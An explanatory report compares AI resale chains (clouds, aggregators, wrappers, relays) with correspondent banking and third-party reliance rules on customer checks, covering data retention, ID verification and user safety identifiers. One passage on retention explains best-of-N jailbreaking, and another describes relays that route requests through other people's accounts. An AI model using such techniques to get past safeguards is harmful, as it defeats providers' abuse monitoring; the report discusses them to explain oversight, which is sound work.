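# Reliance on third-party due diligence and correspondent banking as precedents for AI resellers

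## What is an AI reseller, and why compare it with a bank's intermediary?

An AI reseller is a firm that sells access to an AI model it did not build. The leading companies that build these models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are called frontier providers. Many people use a provider's models without ever opening an account with it. They go through a cloud computing company or an application whose maker pays for the model, and sometimes several firms stand between the user and the provider. The provider may then not know whose request its model is answering. Banks have faced a similar problem for much longer. A bank that moves money for another bank handles payments for people it has never met, and regulators have had to decide who must check those people and who is responsible when the checks fail.

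### One request

Suppose a programmer asks GitHub Copilot to explain a piece of code and picks Claude, Anthropic's model, from the menu. Copilot is a coding assistant from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. It is a wrapper, meaning an application that runs on another company's model. According to GitHub, the Claude models in Copilot run on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google's cloud and Anthropic's own service. If this request goes to AWS, it passes through GitHub's filters for harmful or offensive content and then to Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that hosts models from many companies. Claude produces an answer there, and the answer passes back through GitHub's filters to the programmer, who is the end user.

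The programmer, or the programmer's employer, has a contract with GitHub, which has agreements with the companies that host the model. A firm of GitHub's size can negotiate its own terms, so the standard terms are a better guide to what an ordinary wrapper signs. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic, not AWS, as the seller of Claude. A small software company that builds on Claude through Bedrock therefore has one contract with AWS for its cloud account and another with Anthropic for the model, although under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* it pays AWS. The company's end users are not party to either contract.

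The contract with Anthropic lets the software company use Claude to power products for its own customers. In exchange, the company is responsible for all activity under its account. Its users must follow Anthropic's usage policy, and Anthropic may suspend the company's access if any user breaks it. The company must cooperate with Anthropic's reasonable requests to verify who it is and what it does with the model. If somebody sues Anthropic over material that one of the company's users submitted, the company generally has to defend the claim and pay the judgment. Anthropic therefore has a good deal of power over the company but no contract with its users.

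Anthropic doesn't normally see the request either. Its standard position is that hosting a model on Bedrock or on Vertex AI, Google's equivalent service, gives it no access to what customers send or receive. It makes an exception for what it calls Covered Models, whose inputs and outputs it may keep and review for safety. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers could use one new model of this kind only if they let Anthropic hold their prompts and outputs for 30 days, with human review. AWS's *Data retention*, a guide for its European cloud, labels that sharing mode "legacy", and AWS offers another mode in which its own staff do any review and the model's maker sees nothing. Who in the chain can see a request therefore depends on terms and settings that companies can change within months.

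### The kinds of intermediary

As cloud platforms, AWS, Google and Microsoft host other companies' models and give access to them under their own customer accounts. The seller can vary even within one platform. On AWS's Bedrock, Anthropic sells Claude, while AWS itself sells the Qwen models that the Chinese company Alibaba developed. AWS holds the customer's account in both cases, so the seller's name doesn't reliably show which firm knows the customer. In its broad sense, "reseller" covers a platform whether or not it is the seller.

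An aggregator, such as OpenRouter, offers models from many providers through a single interface, so a customer can switch between them without separate integrations. Under OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026), a business customer must accept the terms of each provider whose model it uses, and each provider keeps sole control over access to its model. OpenRouter may cut off a customer when it detects a violation of those terms or when the provider reports one. The customer may build the service into products for its own end customers but may not otherwise rent or resell it. A wrapper can therefore be built on an aggregator, which adds another firm to the chain.

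Wrappers differ in how much they add. Copilot has its own filters and a specific purpose, whereas a thin wrapper passes users' requests to the model almost unchanged. Some model makers use the wrapper's contract to bind end users indirectly. On Microsoft's hosting service, Foundry, any business that puts Black Forest Labs' models into an application must bind its users to an enforceable agreement and an acceptable use policy. Microsoft gives Black Forest Labs the right to enforce this requirement itself, although Black Forest Labs still does not learn who the users are.

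A contracted reseller has the provider's permission to resell its service. For example, a US agency can order Claude from Carahsoft, a distributor of software to government, but Anthropic's terms for such sales still require the agency and its users to follow the usage policy. Some contracted resellers add a layer to a chain that already includes a cloud platform. TechIntelPro's *CloudKeeper Named Authorized Anthropic Reseller* (2026) describes a firm that sells access to Claude through Bedrock and takes over the buyer's procurement, billing and support. Resellers need specific permission. Under Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network Agreement*, joining the company's partner program does not itself give a firm the right to resell anything.

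A relay operates without the provider's permission. It forwards many people's requests through accounts in somebody else's name, so the provider sees what looks like one customer or several unrelated ones. Anthropic's standard terms forbid resale without its express approval, and OpenRouter forbids customers to invent identities or open multiple accounts to get around its limits. A relay and a thin wrapper may do nearly the same thing technically, but the provider has consented only to the wrapper. The boundary is not sharp, because Anthropic allows customers to power products with Claude but forbids them to resell it, and the clause forbidding resale does not define it.

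Some chains have no provider at the top. Copilot also offers Kimi K2.7 Code, whose developer, Moonshot AI, has published its weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it. GitHub and Microsoft run the model on infrastructure they manage and send no prompts to Moonshot. They therefore have no upstream firm to share the work of checking customers, so the comparison with banking is of little use in such cases.

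### One payment

Suppose a furniture importer in Kampala owes $20,000 to a supplier in Chicago. The importer's bank has no branch in the United States, but it has a dollar account with a large bank in New York. When the importer tells the Ugandan bank to pay, it takes the equivalent in shillings from the importer's account and sends the New York bank a message naming the payer and the payee. The New York bank deducts $20,000 from the Ugandan bank's dollar account and passes the money to the supplier's bank in Chicago.

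The New York bank is the correspondent bank and the Ugandan bank is the respondent bank. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, uses these terms. FATF's *Guidance on correspondent banking services* (2016) describes correspondent banking as a continuing relationship, not a one-off transaction, in which one bank provides another with services such as international transfers, cheque clearing and foreign exchange. Large international banks typically provide these services to thousands of other banks, and small banks depend on the services for access to foreign currencies.

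The New York bank's customer is the Ugandan bank. It generally has no business relationship with the importer, whose name it sees in a payment message. FATF considers cross-border relationships of this kind inherently riskier than domestic ones, and says simplified checks are never appropriate when the correspondent makes payments for its customer's customers. If the $20,000 payment looks unusual, the New York bank can send the Ugandan bank a request for information, normally after the payment has gone through. It might ask how long the importer has held an account, where the importer's money comes from and what the payment was for. It has to rely on the Ugandan bank for the answers.

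### FATF and customer due diligence

FATF publishes Recommendations, which member countries and many others undertake to put into their own law, and national supervisors then apply that law to banks. FATF does not license banks and cannot fine them, so a bank that fails to comply answers to its own supervisor under its own country's law. FATF puts pressure on governments by assessing how well countries comply and listing those with serious shortcomings. The 2016 guidance is weaker than the Recommendations, since FATF describes it as non-binding and leaves national authorities free to regulate correspondent banking under their own legal frameworks. When lawyers write that FATF "requires" something of a bank, they mean that FATF expects countries to require it.

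The central duty in these standards is customer due diligence (CDD), which has four parts. First, a bank must establish the customer's identity and verify it against reliable, independent documents or data. Second, it must identify the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls the customer or on whose behalf a transaction takes place. If a holding company owns the importer's business, the bank must find the people behind the holding company. The *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* (2026), which supplement FATF's standards and come from an international body of banking supervisors called the Basel Committee, warn banks not to rely solely on the customer's written declaration of who those people are. Third, the bank must understand the purpose of the relationship, including roughly how much money will move through the account and how often. Fourth, it must carry out ongoing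 monitoring, which means comparing what the customer does with what the bank expected and keeping its information up to date.

Each bank in the example carries out all four parts on its own customer. The Ugandan bank checks the importer, and the New York bank checks the Ugandan bank, including who owns it, what kinds of customers it plans to serve through the dollar account and what volume of payments to expect. FATF does not ask the New York bank to repeat the Ugandan bank's work on the importer.

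The first three parts of CDD are mainly screening, which takes place before a customer gets access and covers who they are and whether to serve them. The Basel Committee's general rule is that a bank should not open a relationship or carry out any transaction until it has verified the customer's identity. Monitoring comes afterwards and covers the customer's conduct. (Banks also call checking payments against sanctions lists "screening", but here it counts as monitoring because the customer already has an account.) Screening and monitoring depend on each other. For example, a bank can tell that a later payment is unusual by comparing it with the profile it built at the start.

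AI companies also screen customers and monitor use, though less systematically. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025) explains that customers can use most models on Bedrock immediately but must submit a one-time usage form before they first use Anthropic's. This screening is modest, since one form from an organization's management account opens the models to every member account, and the people who later use the organization's products don't fill one in. Anthropic's safety reviews of Covered Models are a form of monitoring. Different firms can easily end up doing the two tasks. A provider may then spot a dangerous request but be unable to tell who made it, while a wrapper that has checked a user's passport may never look at what the user asks.

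### The shared problem, and one large difference

In both chains, the upstream firm supplies the powerful service and the downstream firm knows the customer. The New York bank controls access to dollars but has never met the importer, just as Anthropic controls access to Claude but has never dealt with the programmer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, states that the developer who trains a model is generally not the firm that serves it, and that neither is the user. The firm best placed to check the customer also earns its revenue from that customer, which gives it a reason not to check too closely. The upstream firm can ask questions in both cases, but a correspondent bank's request can extend to the importer's owners and source of funds, while Anthropic's standard clause mentions only the identity of its direct customer and that customer's use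 of the service.

Researchers have proposed that companies renting out computing power should identify their customers as banks do. Ansari reviews these proposals and thinks the argument also applies to firms that serve finished models, but notes a practical obstacle, because the proposals were designed for large, identifiable customers running long computing jobs. Requests to a finished model are small, very numerous and often generated by software.

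Unlike banks, most AI resellers are not licensed or supervised. FATF expects a correspondent bank to find out how well the respondent's home authorities supervise it and whether it has faced a money-laundering investigation. It also forbids dealings with shell banks, which have no physical presence where they are licensed and belong to no supervised group. An AI provider that wants to vet a reseller has no equivalent authority to consult. The main rules that use computing power to decide which AI models need extra oversight don't fill this gap, because, as Ansari found, they attach duties to the training of a model and none to its use. The provider has to get any assurance about a reseller's customer checks through a contract or its own inspection. The fact that banks may trust other banks is therefore a weaker precedent when the intermediary is an unsupervised software company.

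Financial rules do not bind AI companies as sellers of models, so a provider can lawfully ignore FATF's Recommendations when it signs up a reseller. The comparison with banks is still useful. Providers and resellers are writing contracts about who checks whom, and banks have used similar clauses long enough to show where they fail. Legislators considering a duty for either firm can look at what happened when financial regulators imposed one, including the cases in which banks responded by dropping whole classes of customers. A court deciding whether a provider took reasonable care might also want to know how banks handled a similar risk, though it could well conclude that an unlicensed reseller called for more care than a supervised bank, or that the harm was too unlike money laundering for the banks' practice to count for much.

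## Who sees and screens the end user of a resold AI model today?

When people use an AI model through another company's product, that company is usually the only one that can connect a request to a person. The frontier provider or the cloud platform may be able to read the request, but it arrives under the product maker's account. Since 2025, providers have begun verifying the identity of some direct customers and keeping more records of how people use their most capable models, but neither measure identifies the users of another company's product.

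### Identity checks on direct customers

In April 2025, Singh reported that organizations might have to show a government-issued ID before using some of OpenAI's future models (*OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*, 2025). A year later, TechRadar reported that Anthropic users would need an ID for "certain capabilities". Both companies typically ask for ID when a customer wants a particular model or feature, or as part of a safety check, and neither asks everyone who signs up.

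According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a business may have to give its legal name, address, registration or tax number and intended use of OpenAI's services, and OpenAI may check the answers against official records. An individual shows a physical ID and sometimes takes a selfie, and can verify only one account or organization. A customer that fails verification keeps its existing access. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a similar procedure, except that a contractor, Persona, collects and holds the ID images. Anthropic can view them on Persona's system, for example to decide an appeal, but keeps no copies.

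These checks cover the first part of CDD, the customer's identity. OpenAI's also cover some of the third part, the purpose of the relationship. A bank would also have to identify the beneficial owner, but neither company includes this in its list of required information.

Ansari compared what AWS, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered in May 2026 and found that all four could tie a request to a customer's account. AWS, for instance, identifies customers through its access-management system and offers a log for later audits. Ansari distinguishes this account identity from the fuller customer checks that regulators require. Ansari also rated account identity against twelve kinds of adversary, which varied in skill and in their place in the chain. It was adequate against two, partly adequate against two, inadequate against two and irrelevant to the other six.

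The programmer who picks Claude in Copilot has no account with Anthropic, so Anthropic has no occasion to ask for an ID.

### Prompts and logs on the three clouds

When a wrapper uses Claude through a cloud platform, who keeps the prompts and for how long depends on both the model and the cloud.

The launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 didn't change how Bedrock treats older Claude models. AWS gives Claude Opus 4.8 as an example of a model whose content it doesn't retain, whatever the customer's settings. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists the models whose content it does retain. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS stores every prompt and output for up to 30 days and runs automated checks on them, and its staff may read anything the checks flag. For OpenAI's proprietary models, it stores only flagged traffic, also for up to 30 days. AWS doesn't share the stored material with Anthropic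 or OpenAI.

AWS required data sharing with Anthropic when Fable 5 launched, but that sharing had ended by October. Anthropic still has a contractual right to retain and review Covered Model data, although Bedrock doesn't currently support it.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company wants a month of records because some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will get through. A wrapper can make this pattern harder to interpret, because 300 similar requests from its account might come from one attacker or from a class of students with the same assignment.

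Google's Vertex AI is now part of its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Under Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, Google ordinarily logs prompts only when its software detects suspicious activity, and it may keep them for up to 90 days. Customers with a master agreement rather than Google's online terms are exempt by default. For models designated "Advanced AI", including every version of Claude Fable and of OpenAI's GPT Astra, Google logs all prompts and responses and keeps them for up to 30 days. Ansari gave 60 days for these models, based on documents saved in May, but by August Google gave the figure as 30.

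Google also changed its account of who analyzes those logs. In August, Google Cloud mentioned only its own automated tools, but by late November it referred to tools deployed by "Google and Model Providers". Customers who want Fable 5 must agree to share their data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, and a Google Cloud logging guide confirms that the platform can send logs for some Advanced AI models to certain partners. Yet Anthropic's retention page, dated from the summer, says that data retained on Google's platform stays there. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic's software examines the logs inside Google's cloud, but neither company explains the arrangement on these pages.

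The work is divided differently on Microsoft's Foundry. Anthropic's terms name AWS and Google, but not Microsoft, as hosting and managing Claude on their own platforms. Anthropic appears to run the model for Foundry customers and process their prompts itself, while Microsoft manages accounts and billing. Customers set data retention separately for each subscription to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, so a company that keeps zero retention for its other work needs a second subscription to use a Covered Model. Ansari left Microsoft out of the comparison because Azure's OpenAI service is essentially OpenAI's product with Microsoft's business controls added. That is a fair reason to leave out OpenAI's models, but not Claude.

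When a customer buys through AWS, who holds the prompts depends on the service. AWS (2026) offers Fable 5.1 on both Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. With Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic holds the retained data under the same controls as for its direct customers. By default, no Anthropic staff can read the conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example when software flags possible harm. A tamper-proof log records each access.

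CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that Anthropic consulted more than 100 business customers and that many, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that required data retention. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the automated monitoring but lets customers store the data in a cloud environment they control. In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can get a temporary exemption from retention, which lasts until the end of 2026 on Bedrock.

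The exemption covers a customer's own internal applications. Some products built on Claude may extend it to their business customers, but only on terms agreed with Anthropic. This caution makes sense because Anthropic knows less about the people who use those products. Anthropic's real-time filters apply even to exempt customers, so it can block a request without keeping a copy.

### What the cloud reports to the developer

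Anthropic can learn something about a cloud customer without seeing any prompts. It decides which Bedrock customers may use Claude Fable with zero retention, so it presumably knows who has applied. According to *Privacy, Vertex and Claude 3*, an answer on Google's developer forum, Anthropic also reviewed requests for access to its models, and Google sent it the relevant information from each customer's form. The answer dates from the time of Claude 3, so the procedure may have changed.

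It is much less clear what a developer hears about abuse. The 2024 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allowed AWS to send developers anonymized statistics from its detection software, but the current version no longer contains that statement. It says AWS may report apparent child sexual abuse material to the authorities, but doesn't say whether AWS tells Anthropic when it suspends a customer for misusing Claude. Google's abuse-monitoring page doesn't say whether Google does so either. If the cloud companies don't tell Anthropic about these suspensions, a customer suspended by AWS could go to Anthropic directly, and Anthropic would have no warning.

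### What Anthropic requires of wrappers

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to a wrapper's end users as well as to customers of cloud platforms and authorized resellers. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to the terms tracker ConductAtlas. On Bedrock, AWS's own acceptable use policy applies alongside those of the companies whose models it hosts.

Several of Anthropic's prohibitions depend on a wrapper knowing something about its users. The wrapper must not serve people in violation of Anthropic's policy on supported countries or help a banned person get around the ban. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also forbid it to give access to people under US sanctions. Yet neither document requires the wrapper to verify a user's identity, keep logs or send Anthropic an identifier for each user. Nor does either document give it a way to find out whom Anthropic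 has banned.

Anthropic is more specific about what a wrapper must tell its users. The wrapper must disclose that a consumer chatbot is an AI and warn users that the model's factual statements may be false. The wrapper's duty to cooperate with Anthropic's inquiries probably lets Anthropic ask for a particular user's name, but the wrapper may never have collected it.

The policy also prohibits providing access to Claude "through unauthorized means", including services that route requests through consumer subscriptions. This wording covers relays, but the line between a relay and a thin wrapper is still unclear.

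### Codes in place of names

A provider that sees only a wrapper's account can't easily punish one user without punishing the rest. As a partial solution, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a consistent code unique to each user. The developer creates the code by hashing the user's email address or username, which means running it through a function that is hard to reverse. OpenAI can then follow one user's behavior over time without learning the user's name, but it doesn't require developers to send the codes.

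OpenAI gives wrappers a reason to send identifiers for their users. In response to suspicious cybersecurity activity on some models, it may temporarily cut off an entire organization that sends no identifiers. If the organization does send them, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings, which a wrapper with many customers would prefer. OpenAI can also block a user's identifier when it is highly confident that the user has broken its rules, and it currently has no way to unblock one.

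Aggregators pass similar codes to model providers. When a provider requires a user identity, OpenRouter sends a hash that incorporates the identifier its customer supplied, and never the original. Requests without an identifier reach the provider under one identity for the whole OpenRouter account, so one user's abuse can get everyone on that account blocked. *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a comparable feature in an aggregator run by Vercel, a web-hosting company. The feature sends OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta a code that distinguishes a customer's users without revealing who they are.

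A correspondent bank learns more about the end customer than OpenAI does. The New York bank sees the Ugandan importer's name in the payment message, while OpenAI sees a code that only the wrapper can connect to a person. If the wrapper has only asked for an email address, it may not be able to identify the person either. The same person may also have unrelated codes at two different wrappers, and a dishonest wrapper could give a blocked user a new code. Ansari found a similar weakness in the tools for governing models in use generally, which are ready only if the firm serving the model cooperates and the user isn't especially capable.

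### Who sees what

The company that contracts with a customer also holds the payment records. A direct customer pays the provider, a cloud customer normally pays the cloud company, and a wrapper's users pay the wrapper. Payment details can help a firm notice that one person is behind several accounts, but Anthropic's terms for cloud sales don't provide for the cloud company to share them.

The table shows the usual position for each kind of intermediary. Individual contracts may differ.

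| Intermediary | Identity | Content | Payment data | Power to cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct access) | The provider knows the account holder and sometimes checks ID | The provider; Anthropic keeps Covered Model data for at least 30 days by default | The provider | The provider, over the account |
| Cloud platform | The cloud knows its own customer; what it tells the developer is mostly unpublished | AWS on Bedrock; Google, and apparently Anthropic for some models, on Vertex AI; apparently Anthropic on Foundry | The cloud | The cloud, over the account; the developer has a contractual right |
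| Aggregator | The aggregator knows its customer; the provider may get a code for each user | The aggregator handles the request, and the firm running the model receives it | The aggregator | The aggregator, over its customer; the provider, over one code or a whole account |
| Wrapper | The wrapper knows what it asks its users; firms above it get a code at most | The wrapper and the firm running the model | The wrapper | The wrapper, over each user; firms above it, over the wrapper |
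| Contracted reseller | The reseller knows the buyer, and Anthropic may ask the buyer to verify its identity | Depends on how the buyer reaches the model | The reseller | Anthropic, over the buyer; the reseller's own power depends on its contract |
| Relay | The relay knows what it asks; the provider sees somebody else's account | The relay and the firm running the model | The relay has its users' data; the provider has the account's | The relay, over its users; the provider, over any account it detects |

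Who can cut off a cloud customer is less clear than the table suggests. Anthropic's terms allow it to suspend a customer over the conduct of the customer's users, without liability for the customer's losses. But on Bedrock, AWS runs the service. AWS emails questions about suspected violations to the address on the customer's account, and it may suspend a customer just for not replying. Neither company's terms specify whether Anthropic can shut off a Bedrock customer itself or must ask AWS to do it.

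## When a firm relies on another's customer checks, who answers for the mistakes?

An AI provider that wants to know who uses a wrapper has to depend on the wrapper's records. Similarly, when a new customer already has an account at another firm, a bank may choose to use that firm's identity check instead of doing its own. Regulators call this reliance, and their rules differ on who is responsible when the check is wrong.

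Suppose a man opens an account with a stockbroker, firm B, using a forged passport, and B's clerk doesn't notice that the expiry date is earlier than the issue date. The man then applies to a bank, firm A, which relies on B's check and opens an account for him. Under FATF's standards and under EU and UK law, A is responsible for the failed check. Under the US rule, A may escape responsibility if it had good reason to trust B and had signed the required contract with it.

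### FATF's Recommendation 17

FATF lets each country decide whether to allow reliance, and sets the conditions in Recommendation 17. *Recommendation 17*, as reproduced by CFATF, FATF's Caribbean counterpart, limits reliance to the first three parts of customer due diligence (CDD). A may use B's work on who the customer is, who the beneficial owner is and what the relationship is for, but not on the fourth part, ongoing monitoring. This makes sense because A can see the payments through its account and B can't.

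According to Basel Committee guidance, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Using another bank, financial institution or third party* (2020), a bank that relies on another firm may be exempt from making its own checks on a customer when the relationship begins.

When firm A relies on firm B's checks on a customer, A must immediately find out from B the customer's name, whose money he is handling and what he wants the account for. B's confirmation that it has checked him is not enough.

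B can keep the supporting documents, as long as A takes adequate steps to satisfy itself that B will provide copies on request and without delay. A could have spotted the impossible dates by asking for a copy of the passport, but Recommendation 17 doesn't require it to ask in every case.

A must also satisfy itself that some authority regulates, supervises or monitors B for CDD and record-keeping, and that B has measures in place to comply, so it isn't enough for B to hold a license.

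Under the last condition, governments should consider the risk in each country when they decide where B may be based. They may relax this condition and some of the others if A and B belong to the same financial group, the group applies common standards, and an authority supervises the group as a whole.

Meeting every condition lets a firm rely on another's customer checks but doesn't protect it if those checks are wrong, because "ultimate responsibility" stays with the relying firm. The list of amendments to FATF's (2012) Recommendations runs to February 2025 and includes no change to the one on third-party reliance.

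### Reliance, outsourcing and agency

FATF's interpretive note to Recommendation 17 excludes outsourcing and agency from the rules on reliance. In a reliance arrangement, the third party usually has its own relationship with the customer, follows its own procedures and has its own legal duty to carry out customer due diligence. A contractor or agent instead applies the procedures of the firm it acts for, and that firm controls how well it does so.

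The UK tax authority, HMRC, also supervises some businesses' compliance with money laundering rules. In its handbook (*ECSH33550*), it tells inspectors to be careful when a business says it "relies" on somebody, because the business may only mean it assumed somebody else was doing the checks.

HMRC gives the example of an art dealer who enters customers' details into an online verification platform, which searches the electoral roll, sanctions lists and news reports. HMRC classes this as outsourcing, because the platform is not a supervised business, and holds the dealer liable for any failings. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's use of Persona to collect ID images would be outsourcing if Anthropic were a bank.

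In another illustration, an estate agent is selling a property for a company. The company's conveyancer, who handles the legal side of the sale, mentions having checked the company's beneficial owners, so the estate agent does nothing more. Estate agents may rely on conveyancers, but this one never agreed to share its records. In HMRC's view, the estate agent has not relied on anyone and has failed to carry out CDD. HMRC contrasts this with a firm that has a reliance agreement with another company in its group and can send an inspector the records the day after a visit.

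The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, most of which applies from July 2027, has separate articles on outsourcing and reliance. Under the outsourcing article, a firm must notify its supervisor before a contractor starts work and remains fully liable for whatever the contractor does or fails to do. It must also check regularly that the contractor is following the firm's procedures. A contractor can collect and verify a customer's passport, but, with narrow exceptions, the firm itself must decide whether to accept the customer and what risk profile to assign.

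### The EU and the UK

The EU regulation keeps FATF's principle that ultimate responsibility stays with A. It adds that A and B must have a written agreement, and that B must hand over the customer's information, along with any supporting documents A requests, within five working days. Inside a corporate group, an internal procedure can replace the agreement. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, must issue guidelines by July 10, 2027 on when reliance is acceptable, including when B has checked the customer remotely.

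In the UK, under regulation 39 of *The Money Laundering, Terrorist Financing and Transfer of Funds* (2017), a firm that relies on another "remains liable for any failure" to apply customer due diligence measures. The relying firm must be able to get copies of the other firm's documents immediately on request, and the other firm must agree to keep them for a set period. A firm can't rely on one in a country under a Financial Action Task Force "call for action", the category for the most serious shortcomings, unless that firm is a branch or majority-owned subsidiary that meets group standards. HMRC adds that a firm can't rely on another for the enhanced checks that high-risk customers require.

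Under UK law, A also remains liable when it uses an agent or contractor. The choice between reliance and outsourcing affects who may do the work and whose procedures they follow, but not A's liability.

### The US safe harbor

US law starts from a narrower duty. Under the eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, every bank must have a written program for identifying its customers. The bank must collect at least each customer's name, address, identification number and, for an individual, date of birth, and verify their identity within a reasonable time after opening the account.

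A bank may let another financial institution carry out any part of this program for a customer the two firms share. Three conditions apply:

- The reliance must be reasonable under the circumstances.
- The other institution must have a federal financial regulator and be subject to a "program rule", which is a rule requiring it to run an anti-money-laundering program.
- The other institution must sign a contract requiring it to certify every year that it has implemented its anti-money-laundering program and will perform the specified parts of the bank's identification program.

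According to *Customer Identification Programs for Banks, Savings Associations, Credit Unions* (2003), in which the Treasury Department and the banking agencies jointly announced the rule, a bank "will not be held responsible" for the other institution's failure to check customers properly if it can show that its reliance was reasonable and that it obtained the contract and certifications. If any condition is missing, the bank remains solely responsible. This safe harbor appears in the agencies' explanation of the rule, not in the rule's text.

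Banks had asked permission to share customer checks so that a customer with accounts at several firms would not have to repeat them. Some also wanted car dealers and mortgage brokers to verify borrowers' identities for them. The agencies allowed this too, but without the safe harbor. A dealer who checks a borrower's license for the bank acts as the bank's agent, and the bank is ultimately responsible for the dealer's mistakes.

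The safe harbor covers only the identification program, and the bank must still meet its other duties, including reporting suspicious activity. A separate US rule on beneficial owners has a similar reliance provision.

The US provision also lacks Recommendation 17's separate requirements that A obtain the customer's information immediately and be able to get copies of the documents. Under the contract, B performs parts of A's identification program, which FATF associates with outsourcing. In practice, the US rule relies more than FATF's on B's regulator and B's written promise, and less on A having the customer's information.

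| | FATF | EU | UK | US banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom A may rely on | A firm regulated, supervised or monitored for CDD | A supervised firm under EU or equivalent rules | A supervised firm under UK or equivalent rules | A financial institution with a federal regulator and a program rule |
| Customer information | Immediately | Within five working days | Immediately | No separate condition |
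| Copies of documents | On request, without delay | On request, within five working days | On request, immediately | No separate condition |
| Agreement with B | No set form | Written agreement | Arrangements for copies and record-keeping | Contract with annual certification |
| Who answers for B's failure | A | A | A | Not A, if it met the conditions |

### Investment advisers without a program rule

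US broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers, have a customer identification rule with the same reliance provision. Many of their customers come through investment advisers registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 2003, no rule required these advisers to have an anti-money-laundering program, so brokers were not allowed to rely on their checks.

FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that writes anti-money-laundering rules, had proposed a program rule for advisers that year. In a February 2004 letter, SEC staff said they would not recommend enforcement against a broker that treated a registered adviser as if it were already subject to a program rule. According to the SEC's *Financial Recordkeeping and Reporting of Currency and Foreign Transactions* (2005), which extended this relief, the other conditions of the reliance provision still applied. The 2004 letter was to lapse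 after one year, or sooner if the program rule took effect.

The stopgap relief is still in place. FinCEN withdrew its proposal in 2008, made another in 2015 and issued a final rule in August 2024, which was to take effect on January 1, 2026. SEC's *No-Action Relief Under Broker-Dealer Customer Identification Program Rule* (2024) extended the relief to that date. The Treasury then exempted advisers from the new rule until January 1, 2028. SEC's *No-Action Relief Under Broker-Dealer Customer Identification Program Rule* (2025), issued on December 3, 2025, extended the relief for the thirteenth time, to match the Treasury's new date.

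The terms became stricter in 2011. Schulte Roth & Zabel's *SEC Extends and Modifies Its No-Action Relief for BDs* (2011), a law firm's note to clients, explained that SEC staff were reluctant to extend the relief on the old terms after FinCEN withdrew its proposal. Besides certifying its program each year, an adviser now had to keep the program up to date, promptly tell the broker about suspicious activity it found during the checks, and provide its records of the checks to the SEC or law enforcement on request.

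The broker also had to investigate the adviser, at the start and throughout the relationship, in proportion to the risk that the adviser and its customers posed. SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, suggested that a broker might obtain a copy of the adviser's procedures, a completed questionnaire or a written attestation. Schulte Roth & Zabel thought that staff found these suggestions generally acceptable. If so, a broker could meet much of this condition without testing any customer files.

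SIFMA's *Request for No-Action Relief under Broker-Dealer Customer Identification Program Rule* (2018) argued that advisers often have the most direct relationship with the customer and can most easily get the documents. It added that advisers are often reluctant to let a broker contact their customers because they see the broker as a competitor. SIFMA represents firms that benefit from the relief, but the second point is plausible and probably applies to AI. A company that sells a wrapper may not want to give its users' names to OpenAI or Anthropic, because both sell their own applications.

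The letters are weaker than a rule because they state only how staff will approach enforcement, express no legal conclusions and can be withdrawn. A broker that delegates its checks to an adviser outside the letters' terms remains solely responsible for them and must actively monitor the adviser's work.

For more than twenty years, contracts have substituted for a missing legal duty, but only for advisers registered with the SEC, which has its own authority over them. The letters are therefore not a precedent for relying on a firm that has no regulator.

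### Who answers for the forged passport

Liability depends first on how convincing the forgery was. US law requires procedures that let a bank form a "reasonable belief" about who its customer is, and UK law makes a firm liable for failing to apply the required measures. Neither law requires the firm to be right every time. If the forgery would have fooled a competent clerk following suitable procedures, A and B may both have complied and have no failure to answer for.

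The passport in the example had impossible dates, so B's check was inadequate. Under the UK and EU rules, A's supervisor can hold A responsible even if A chose B carefully, received all the information and signed a proper agreement. B has its own duty toward the man as its customer, so B's supervisor can act against B as well. A may be able to recover its losses from B, depending on their agreement.

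In the US, A is not responsible for B's mistake if A met the conditions, although B still has to answer to its own regulator for the account it opened. If A failed to obtain the required certification, A is solely responsible for identifying the man, even though B's clerk made the same mistake. A also loses its protection if its reliance was unreasonable, for example because it knew that B often accepted defective documents.

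If B had checked the passport as A's agent, A would be responsible under US, UK and EU law alike.

### What each rule encourages

A firm that answers for another's mistakes has a reason to find out how good the other firm's checks are, but also a reason to repeat them, which loses most of the savings that reliance was meant to bring. Practitioners' complaints are consistent with this. Sultan, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 compliance officers from financial institutions and their regulators for *The correlation of Financial Action Task Force recommendations*. They found Recommendation 17 restrictive, contradictory, time-consuming and seriously lacking in standardization, and concluded that it hindered digital sign-up and the use of new financial technology.

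Compliance officers unsurprisingly find the rule burdensome, since they have to do the work it creates. Interviews also can't show whether a firm accepts more forged passports when it relies on another firm's checks than when it does its own. That comparison would be the most useful evidence for choosing between the rules.

A safe harbor encourages firms to share checks, but it gives A less reason to look closely at B's work. Once A has reasonable grounds for reliance and the right documents on file, it gains little legal protection from reviewing a sample of B's customer files. The review might even uncover problems that made further reliance unreasonable. Regulators could reduce this problem by making such a review a condition of the protection. SEC staff required brokers to investigate advisers, but did not specifically require them to review customer files.

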